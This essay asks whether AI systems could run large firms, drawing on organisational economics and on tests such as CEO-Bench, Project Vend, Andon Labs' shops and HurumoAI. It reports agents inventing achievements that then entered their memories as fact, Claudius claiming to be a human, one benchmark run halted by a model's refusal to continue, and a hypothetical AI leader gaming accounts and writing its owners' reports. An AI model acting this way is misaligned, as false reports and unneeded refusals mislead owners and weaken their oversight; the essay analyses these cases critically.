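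van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, quote the evidence that Williamson used. The psychologist Bartlett asked people to pass on stories and drawings in a chain, each working from the previous person's version. After 18 people had redrawn an owl, it was recognisably a cat. People who retold stories were often satisfied that they had kept everything important. Williamson concluded that control falls even when everybody shares the leader's aims, and falls further when they don't.

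This loss can limit the size of a firm. In a simplified version of Williamson's model, suppose each front-line worker earns $1 and would produce $2 of value if all their work served the leader's aims. Each manager supervises ten people and earns twice as much as each of them, so wages total about $1.25 per front-line worker. With four steps from the top to the front line, 66% of the workers' effort serves the leader's aims. Each then produces $1.31, and the firm earns six cents on each of its 10,000 front-line workers. A fifth step would let it employ 100,000, but each would produce only $1.18 and the firm would lose money.

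If each step preserved 99% of the intent, the firm could add more than 40 steps before it lost money. Ten steps would be enough to employ everyone on Earth, so something else would limit the firm's size first.

A leader can also reduce the number of steps by widening each manager's span of control, the number of subordinates a manager can direct effectively. The table shows how much of the leader's intent would reach a million front-line workers.

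| People under each manager | Steps to the front line | Intent left if 90% survives each step | Intent left if 99% survives each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 53% | 94% |
| 100 | 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 81% | 98% |

A human manager with 100 subordinates has a tenth as much time for each as a manager with ten, so more will probably go wrong at each step. Copying a digital manager would largely avoid this trade-off, since each subordinate could have a copy's full attention. But the copies would then have to keep one another informed.

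A computer can forward a message through any number of layers without changing a word, so most of the information loss would come from summarising and interpreting. Williamson noted that a leader who takes on more activities has to accept less detail about each. A digital mind could take on more before losing detail, because it can read more. But Tran and Kiela's sequential teams lost accuracy even though their members ran on the same model, so copies of a digital mind would probably still lose some information at each step, though less than people do.

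van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson. They simulated how the quality of communication changes over time and concluded that every organisation, hierarchical or not, eventually becomes uncontrollable, even if nothing around it changes. By "uncontrollable" they mean that the leader has too little reliable information to work out what is wrong, and so can't fix it. A digital leader could escape this by checking the original records instead of the reports about them, provided that the records are accurate.

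Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that whether control loss limits a firm's size depends on supervision, and that a tall hierarchy sets no limit if employees can't tell when their boss is watching. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, citing a mathematical refutation from 1981. A digital leader could easily monitor employees constantly, but monitoring deals with idleness better than with misunderstanding, because an employee who has misread an instruction will follow the wrong version whether or not anyone is watching.

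### One talented manager or several copies

In *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (Lucas, 1978), a firm's size depends on its manager's talent. People differ in managerial talent, and the theory determines who should manage, who should work for them and how many workers each manager should have. As the economist Luis Garicano explains in an online thread, the main implication is that more talented managers can run larger firms efficiently, so their earnings rise more than in proportion to their talent.

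Suppose, for illustration, that a manager of talent *z* with *n* workers produces *z*√*n*, and each worker costs 1. The square root reflects the manager's limited attention, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. A manager with a talent of 20 should hire 100 workers, who produce 200 and leave 100 after wages. A manager with twice the talent, 40, should hire four times as many workers, 400, who produce 800 and leave 400.

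Talented people are scarce and can't be in two places, but a digital manager can be copied. Four copies with a talent of 20, each in charge of 100 workers, would also produce 800, so in this example they are as good as one manager with twice the talent, as long as the four groups don't need to coordinate. If the groups all have to design parts for the same aircraft, the single manager has an advantage that the formula leaves out.

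Rosen (1982), in *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings*, gives a reason to put the best mind at the top. Because a leader's talent affects everyone below, its effects multiply down the chain of command. If a better decision makes each of 100,000 workers 1% more productive, the gain equals the output of 1,000 extra workers. The harm from a bad decision multiplies in the same way, and perfectly obedient copies would carry it out, whereas people at lower levels of a human organisation may ignore it.

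### Passing hard problems upward

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) treats a hierarchy as a way to economise on knowledge. Front-line workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest to specialists, so experts don't spend time on routine work. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies* (Garicano and Hubbard) estimates that such hierarchies raise the output of American law firms by at least 30%.

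A simple version of the model has workers who can each solve a share *z* of the problems they meet, and an expert who spends a fraction *h* of a working period on each request for help. The expert can support

1/(*h*(1 − *z*))

workers. If workers solve 80% of their problems and each request takes a tenth of a period, one expert can support 50 workers. Halving the time per request raises this to 100, and so does training workers to solve 90% of problems.

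These two improvements have opposite effects on where an organisation keeps its knowledge. When asking becomes easier, workers don't need to know as much. If each request took half as much of the expert's time as it originally did, the expert could support the same 50 workers even if they solved only 60% of their problems, so more decisions would move up to the expert. When learning becomes easier, workers can solve more problems themselves and decisions move down. AI makes both asking and learning easier, so we can't tell from the model alone whether it will concentrate decisions at the top.

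*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI agents to this model. All the agents have the same knowledge, and computing power is so abundant that human time is the scarcer resource. "Autonomous" agents can do projects and give advice, while "non-autonomous" ones can only advise.

| Kind of AI | Effect on human jobs | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, knows as much as a front-line worker | People move from routine work to solving harder problems | The most knowledgeable people, and the least knowledgeable only if the AI is good enough |
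| Autonomous, knows as much as an expert | People move from solving harder problems to routine work | The most and the least knowledgeable people |
| Non-autonomous | The least knowledgeable people turn to AI for help, if it knows enough to be useful | Mainly the least knowledgeable people |

Total output is higher with autonomous AI than with AI that can only advise, because advice-only AI leaves some of the computing power idle. People who know exactly as much as an autonomous AI always lose, since it can replace them. If that AI is as good as today's experts, many of those who lose would be today's managers.

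No firm in the model uses AI as both worker and expert, because a worker gains nothing by taking a problem to an expert who knows the same things. This challenges Patel's automated firm, where copies do every job including management, but not decisively, because the model leaves out other reasons to have a manager, such as checking work or choosing between projects. Ide and Talamàs also find that a weaker AI can remain in use alongside a stronger one if it needs much less computing. A firm could then use weaker models for routine work and a stronger one at the top, which is close to what Patel proposes.

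The model also shows that a human leader could suddenly become unnecessary. If a person can solve any problem in a tenth of a working period, and AI agents can solve 90% of their problems, the person can support 100 agents by solving the ten problems the agents can't. If the agents improve to 99%, the person can support 1,000 agents but still solves ten problems. The person's contribution stays the same as the agents improve, then falls to zero when they can solve everything.

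The agents in this story always know when they need help, but real models can be confidently wrong, as the repeated wrong answers of GPT-4.1 and Claude showed. An agent that doesn't recognise a hard problem won't pass it on, and its leader, human or digital, may not hear about the problem until it has caused damage.

### How much chief executives matter

A better leader is worth having only if leaders make a difference to their organisations. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed about 500 senior managers who each worked for at least two large American firms, to see whether the same habits appeared at both. Knowing who the managers were explained, on average, about four percentage points more of the variation in what firms did, such as how often they bought other companies. The return on a firm's assets was about 3% higher under a manager in the top quarter, and about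 3% lower under one in the bottom quarter. Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have shown that managers caused these differences, because firms don't choose their managers at random.

Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to repeat the study and found weaker effects. They then randomly reassigned managers in the data to firms where they had never worked. These random assignments produced results about as strong as the real ones, so much of the original finding may come from the statistical method.

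Illness provides a better test. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, combined the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms with hospital records. When a chief executive spent ten days in hospital, the firm's operating profitability fell by 5.8% of its average level. The effect was about half as large for other senior managers. The results held when Bennedsen and colleagues looked only at illnesses that stress doesn't cause, so it is unlikely that bad results were making the executives ill.

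Ten days in hospital usually means a much longer absence from work. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who weren't hospitalised. A digital leader would never fall ill, but a technical failure could remove it on the same day from every firm that used it.

While the Danish study compares having a leader with temporarily not having one, Gabaix and Landier's *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008) compares good leaders with even better ones. Gabaix and Landier assume that firms compete for talent and that the best executives run the largest firms, then use pay to work out how much difference talent makes. They estimate that if a firm replaced the 250th-ranked American chief executive with the best one for a year, at no extra cost, its value would rise by only 0.016%, or about $4 million for a firm worth $25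 billion.

The number is small because that firm should already have acted on a larger gain. If a better executive would cost it an extra $25 million and raise its value by more than 0.1%, it would gain more than it paid by hiring them. This assumes that boards can recognise talent, and Gabaix and Landier accept that true differences in ability are surely larger than the observable ones.

### A leader better than any person

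The estimate of 0.016% describes differences among people who had reached the top of large companies. The curve that Gabaix and Landier fitted has an upper limit on human talent, and the best executive is more than 97% of the way from the 250th to that limit. The limit is derived from human pay, so it need not apply to a digital mind. The best chess grandmasters also differ only slightly in skill, and nobody could have predicted from that small spread how far programs would surpass them all.

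Human leaders also all have one body and limited waking hours, so comparing them with each other can't measure the effect of these constraints. Dessein and Santos argue in *Managerial Style and Attention* that scarce attention magnifies small differences between managers in complex environments, because managers concentrate on what they already know best. A leader who could attend to everything might run a company in a way no human has tried, so we can't use data on human leaders to predict how well that would work.

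Patel's suggestion that Google could spend $100 billion a year on a digital chief executive depends on the leader having an effect on the company's value far outside the human range. At a company worth $4 trillion, the leader would have to add 2.5% to that value each year to cover the cost. This is more than 150 times the gap between the first and the 250th human executive.

There are also reasons to expect less from AI leaders. Amodei's remark that pilots are no use without planes applies to leaders too. Much of a leader's value to a firm is an advantage over rivals, which would disappear if the rivals used the same model. Customers might still benefit from better-run companies, but no single owner could charge much for that.

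### Whether people would take orders from a machine

Herbert Simon called the set of instructions a worker is willing to follow the "area of acceptance". A driver who accepts a delivery route from software may refuse if it tells them to move to another city or dismiss a friend. If people accept fewer kinds of instruction from a machine, a digital leader will have less authority than a human one with the same title.

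In the field experiment on AI interviewers, job applicants did better than with human interviewers, which suggests that people can deal with a machine on a matter that affects their careers. But an interview is short and an applicant can walk away afterwards, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether employees would follow a digital leader through a round of job losses.

A company could have human managers pass on the digital leader's decisions. Some of the leader's intent gets lost along the way, but the loss may be worth it because a manager who knows the staff can explain an order, or report that it won't work. In a firm with no human employees the difficulty mostly disappears, but the firm would still have to deal with human customers, suppliers and officials.

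### Promises that somebody has to keep

A leader makes many promises, such as telling a supplier that the company will still be buying parts in five years. Formal promises are usually contracts with the company, which is still bound by them after its chief executive leaves. A digital mind could negotiate such contracts without being a party to them, and a court could still make the company pay if it broke them.

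Personal punishment matters more when breaking the rules is profitable. Suppose a company could gain $10 million by hiding a fault, with a 20% chance of a $20 million fine. The expected fine is only $4 million, so a leader who cared only about profit would hide the fault. A human executive might refuse for fear of prison. To deter a digital leader, the fine would have to exceed $50 million, or the law would have to punish the people who chose the leader and set its aims.

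Informal promises are harder to replace. An employee who takes on a risky project because the boss has promised to remember it later relies on the boss's character and memory. A digital leader could remember perfectly, and its owner could publish its instructions so everyone knew how it would treat such promises. But the owner could also change the instructions, so the promise would be only as reliable as the owner.

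Insurance could cover some of the losses. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* already lets a company secure the honesty of its officers or agents with a bond, which pays the company if they act dishonestly. An insurer might test a digital leader and then offer a bond for it. But if 1,000 companies used the same model, a single flaw could produce 1,000 claims at once, so the insurer would have to charge more or limit how many companies it covered.

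### Judging a leader who knows more

Shareholders already judge leaders whose decisions they don't fully understand. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, studied how share prices moved when chief executives died. The deaths of older chief executives tended to increase a firm's value, and many executives seem to have been reducing their firms' value. The price movements also predicted how the firm's operations would change afterwards, so shareholders could apparently tell which leaders were good without being able to do the job themselves.

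Copying could make it easier to tell a digital leader's skill from luck. Suppose a leader adds one percentage point to a firm's yearly return, while luck typically moves it by ten points in either direction. Separating the two with reasonable confidence would take about 400 years of results from one firm, which is more evidence than any board has had about a human candidate. If copies of the same leader ran 400 similar firms, one year would be enough, provided that the firms' luck was independent.

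However, the owners can see in the results only what the accounts measure. A leader who knows far more than they do could raise this year's profit by neglecting repairs that will be due in ten years, and could write the reports they rely on. Shareholders of ordinary companies have some protection because employees, journalists and rival bidders examine the business independently. An owner who replaced all the managers with copies of the leader would lose much of the protection that comes from inside the firm. The owner could hire a different model as an auditor, but this would help only if it didn't share the leader's blind spots.

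### What company law allows

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where each director must be a "natural person", meaning a human being, so a digital mind can't sit on their boards. The board must manage the company or direct those who do, unless the law or the company's founding certificate provides otherwise.

The section on officers, who include the chief executive, does not explicitly require them to be human. It leaves their titles and duties to the company's bylaws or its board. But it refers to the "person" who holds an office, so a court might still decide that an officer has to be human. A cautious company could give the title to a human and let the digital mind make most of the decisions.

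The Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on information from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts chosen with reasonable care. It's unclear whether advice from a digital mind would count, because the wording on experts again refers to a "person". If it did, directors could approve plans they barely understood and still have legal protection. If it didn't, they would have a strong reason to ask human experts to check the plans, which would slow the company down.

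Shareholders can usually remove directors by majority vote, with or without a reason, so the rule that directors must be human gives shareholders people they can hold responsible. But those people may have little real control. Suppose a digital leader makes 10,000 decisions a day and refers one in a thousand to the board. Ten decisions a day is a lot for a part-time board, and the digital leader would choose which ten the board saw. The directors could also review a random sample of the other 9,990, but they would need enough time and expertise to recognise a bad decision.

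## Tests of AI systems in charge of a business

Since 2025, researchers and start-ups have put AI agents in charge of a simulated software company, an office snack shop, a gift shop, a café and several small online businesses. These businesses are all much smaller than a large organisation, but the tests show some of the mistakes AI systems make when their decisions build on one another for months.

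### A simulated software company

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests AI agents by having them run a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. An agent runs it for 500 simulated days, and its score is the cash left at the end. If the cash falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run stops. The agent controls the company by writing code that uses 34 tools for jobs such as setting prices, buying advertising, improving the product and negotiating with business customers.

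The simulation has 26 groups of customers with different budgets and tastes. Customers subscribe if the product seems good enough for its price, but the agent can't see how satisfied they are or what they would pay, so it has to infer this from sales records, cancellations and complaints on a simulated social network. Most costs come immediately, but much of the revenue comes weeks later. Competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect. At the start of each week, the agent loses its record of what it has done, except for a file of notes that it can edit.

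Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each and ranked them by their best run. Thirteen models never finished with more than their starting $1 million, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy.

Early press reports give much higher scores because they describe the first version of the paper. The table compares the figures in The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* with those in the paper's July revision.

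| | Best run, first version | Best run, revised version | Bankrupt runs, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |
| Simple rule-based program | $15.76 million | $15.76 million | Not applicable |

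The program ranked fourth in the first version and beat every model in the revised one. Its score didn't change, so the simulated market probably hadn't changed much either. The models' scores must depend heavily on luck or on details of how the agents run. For example, Chen and colleagues found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took fewer steps and earned less when they ran inside the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. In the first version, according to The Decoder, one Fable 5 run stopped because the model refused to continue, and Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests in the other two runs.

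Ranking models by their best run also favors erratic ones. GPT-5.6 Sol came second, although two of its three companies were bankrupt by about day 190. Still, an investor who had started all three would have turned $3 million into $11.3 million. An erratic model would suit the owner Patel imagines, who starts a hundred versions of a company and closes the worst, but not a country that has only one health service.

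### What separated the winners from the losers

The rule-based program never calls a language model. It sets its prices once and focuses on one group of customers. It spends $6,000 a day on improvements for them and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to them. It does no market research or negotiation.

The comparison favours the program in two ways. Chen and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings in the same simulated market and kept the best, while each model had three attempts. The program also advertises through the best channel for its customers, which the agents had to discover. Still, an agent that controls a company through code could easily have written such a program, so the hard part was working out what the program should do. Chen and colleagues loosely estimate that a perfect player could finish with $2.2 billion, about 140 times the program's score.

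Part of the program's success probably comes from where it spent its development money. In the simulation, competitors quickly copy general product improvements but find it harder to copy improvements made for one group. The program spent about 97% of its development money on its chosen group. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on specific groups, Opus 4.8 spent 51%, and Grok 4.20, which never lasted more than 59 days, spent 11%.

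Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also predicted their cash four weeks ahead more accurately than three of the models that always went bankrupt. They put more of their advertising into the best channel and wrote more if-then plans in their notes. These comparisons cover only five models, and stronger models differ from weaker ones in many ways, so we can't tell which habits mattered most.

Some of the analysis was impressive. On day 231, Opus 4.8 grouped its customers by join date and plan. It found that 71% of its earliest customers on one plan had cancelled when their payment came due, compared with 3% on another, and used the difference to forecast the next week's revenue. Opus 4.7 mostly responded to trouble by cutting spending and waiting, which kept some of its companies in business but never made them profitable.

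However, Opus 4.8 had no customers left by the middle of its best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420. Both had built up cash and let the business disappear. This barely lowers a score that counts only cash on the last day, but the owners of a real company would usually want it to keep earning money. Fable 5 was the only one of the three top models that still had customers in the final week.

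Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days, and no model made a profit. They conclude that models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal. That conclusion seems too harsh, because the investments take longer than 50 days to pay off. Fable 5's best company had fallen to about $626,000 on day 30, before growing to $12.6 million.

### A shopkeeper and its chief executive

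Real customers can do things that no simulation includes. In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisting of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. It lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. It also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

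Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It also had a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, who set sales targets and whose approval it needed for financial decisions. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

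The boss, Seymour Cash, doesn't seem to have been the reason the shop did better. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which cost the shop more. A $10 item sold at a 20% discount still brings in $8, while a refunded one brings in nothing. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

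Anthropic thinks the chief executive may even have been a hindrance, because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were enthusiastic until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. This fits Ide and Talamàs's point that an expert can't help a worker who knows the same things. It is also a small reason to doubt Patel's plan to replace Google's managers with copies of one mind.

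A third agent, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, was more useful, and Anthropic attributes this partly to its having a separate job. One of the most effective changes was to require Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Its quotes then became higher and more realistic. The shop gained more from this procedure than from having a leader, although the procedure's effect is hard to separate from those of the better models and new tools, and customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

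Both agents remained easy to fool. One employee persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a department had voted on a name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to the job. Anthropic later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to trick the system, and they got it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them run a business like a friend who wants to be nice.

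### AI managers with human staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and put an agent called Luna in charge. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, which would cover about 13 months of rent if Luna spent it on nothing else. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired two people.

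The shop has not done well. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in the shop's first weeks that Luna had made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop had still made no profit in August, and in September a visitor found no customers there. But nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison, and a good human manager might also have struggled to pay that rent by selling candles and books.

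*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Luna's first dismissal, which is the best evidence on how an AI system manages people. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and only gave warnings and arranged extra training. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

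Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. The AI boss was too lenient in this case, as Claudius and Seymour Cash had been with customers, although people often fear that an AI boss would be ruthless. One dismissal can't show how AI managers usually behave. The stakes were also low because Andon Labs formally employs all the staff and guarantees their pay, so the case is weak evidence about whether people would accept a machine's authority over their income.

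Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ended its best run in CEO-Bench with about $38,000. Fable 5 ended its best run with about 330 times as much. The shop therefore tests an ordinary model, and a stronger one might have remembered the policy.

The company's shops and cafés have a small hierarchy of agents, according to Fortune (2026). A lead agent acts as chief executive, and others handle purchasing, logistics and customer messages. When a café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by telephone and made the offers. These systems already seem able to handle hiring from beginning to end, although nobody has reported whether they choose better people than a human manager would.

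Early results can be misleading, as they were for a Stockholm café run by an AI agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared in May, after about two weeks of trading. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café earned, even before coffee, rent and wages. Some of the first customers had probably come to see the AI.

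High token costs would matter less in a bigger business. Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench used $265 of computing over 500 simulated days and ended with $12.6 million. An AI leader's thinking costs about the same whether a decision affects ten customers or ten million, so we can't infer much from the cafés about whether a large company could afford one.

### Companies staffed or bought for AI

The journalist Evan Ratliff set up a company called HurumoAI with AI agents as its staff and executives. The agents reported achievements they had invented. These reports went into the agents' stored memories, and the agents later treated them as facts. They also managed a human intern badly.

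Luna failed to look up a true record, while Ratliff's agents relied on false ones. One of a digital leader's main advantages over a person is that it can read every document in an organisation, but this is much less useful if its own agents write some of the documents and nobody checks them. An invented sales figure could end up in a budget, a hiring plan and a report to shareholders, and each would seem to confirm the others.

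In July 2026 the start-up Skyfall AI planned to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail company and let its AI run much of it, according to Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*. The founders said they had first tested the system on *RollerCoaster Tycoon*, a computer game about running a theme park. By November Skyfall had bought three businesses and put a system called Steve in charge of them.

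One of the three businesses that Steve-001 runs has increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, and another still earns 3% less than when Skyfall bought it, according to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026). Percentages like these are difficult to interpret for small businesses. A company could achieve the same 127.7% increase by growing from $1,000 to $2,277 a month, even if it spent more than the extra $1,277 on advertising. It's also unclear how much the businesses would have grown under their previous owners.

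Steve isn't fully in charge, either. Skyfall AI calls Steve "the world's first AI CEO" but says in the same announcement that a human owner still sets the direction and makes the decisions critical to the business. Steve allocates resources and runs daily operations, while people are still responsible for the results.

### What newer models do better

Some early failures have largely disappeared. Claudius stopped selling most things at a loss once it ran on a newer model and could see its costs, and stricter instructions ended the all-night conversations. CEO-Bench compares models more systematically because it tested older and newer ones from the same families.

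| Older and newer model | Best final cash | Bankrupt runs out of three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.6 Sol | $33,000, then $11.3 million | 2, then 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, then 4.8 | $71,000, then $2.4 million | 1, then 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, then 5 | $38,000, then $64,000 | 1, then 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, then 3.5 Flash | $0, then $75,000 | 3, then 0 |
| GLM 5.1, then 5.2 | $0, then $54,000 | 3, then 2 |

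Every newer model earned more in its best run than the older one. In the two model families where the older model always went bankrupt, the newer one survived at least some of the time. In the other three, the newer model was no more reliable, going bankrupt just as often as the older one.

Three runs are too few to be sure of this. When one run in three ends in bankruptcy, the true bankruptcy rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The models are also no longer the latest, since EurekaBench has already tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A similar jump in ability could easily let the best models outperform the rule-based program.

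### From a shop to a large organisation

None of these tests had more than a handful of human employees, and CEO-Bench had none. CEO-Bench reduces the product to a single number for quality and leaves out legal compliance, security and raising money. An agent improves the product by spending money and waiting, whereas the leader of a real company would have to persuade engineers who think the plan is wrong, or a division head who expects to lose staff because of it.

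*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) describes a test closer to this part of the job, in which a model must reallocate a company's resources after considering the views of several executives. The test covers 13 situations in seven invented companies, and each model faces each situation once. The same model writes the executives' advice, so the advisers have no information that the chief executive lacks and no departments of their own to protect.

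Office politics would probably be harder for current models than business decisions. Anthropic's employees tricked Claudius mostly for fun, although some tried to buy gold bars from it for less than the market price. Claudius also believed in an election that had never been held. In a large company, thousands of people have a budget, a promotion or a contract at stake, and they would soon learn which claims an AI leader accepts without checking. Such a leader might, for example, believe a made-up forecast.

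A large organisation, however, has people and procedures to catch some of the mistakes that Claudius made. A legal department would have stopped the onion contract, and a personnel department would have noticed an employee who was late for three-quarters of their shifts. The agents in these tests often had to do the work of both the leader and every specialist, so some of their failures may be due more to the size of the business than to their ability to lead it.

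Rare crises seldom occur in such short tests. If a kind of disaster hits a company once in 20 years on average, the chance that it happens in a given 500-day period is only about 7%. The results of important decisions can also take longer than 500 days to appear. A car maker may need five years to learn whether a new factory was a good idea, and an agent that neglected maintenance for 500 days might look better than one that paid for it.

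Longer simulations would be affordable, since 20 simulated years would cost about $3,900 at the daily cost of Fable 5's best run. But nobody knows how to write rules that make thousands of simulated employees, rivals and politicians behave like real ones for 20 years, and an agent could score well by exploiting errors in the rules.

A large retail chain could run a more realistic test by giving AI managers to 100 branches chosen at random and leaving human managers in another 100. If luck typically moves a branch's yearly return by ten percentage points, one year would probably be enough to detect an average difference of about four points between the two groups. The chain couldn't test an AI chief executive this way, because it has only one head office.
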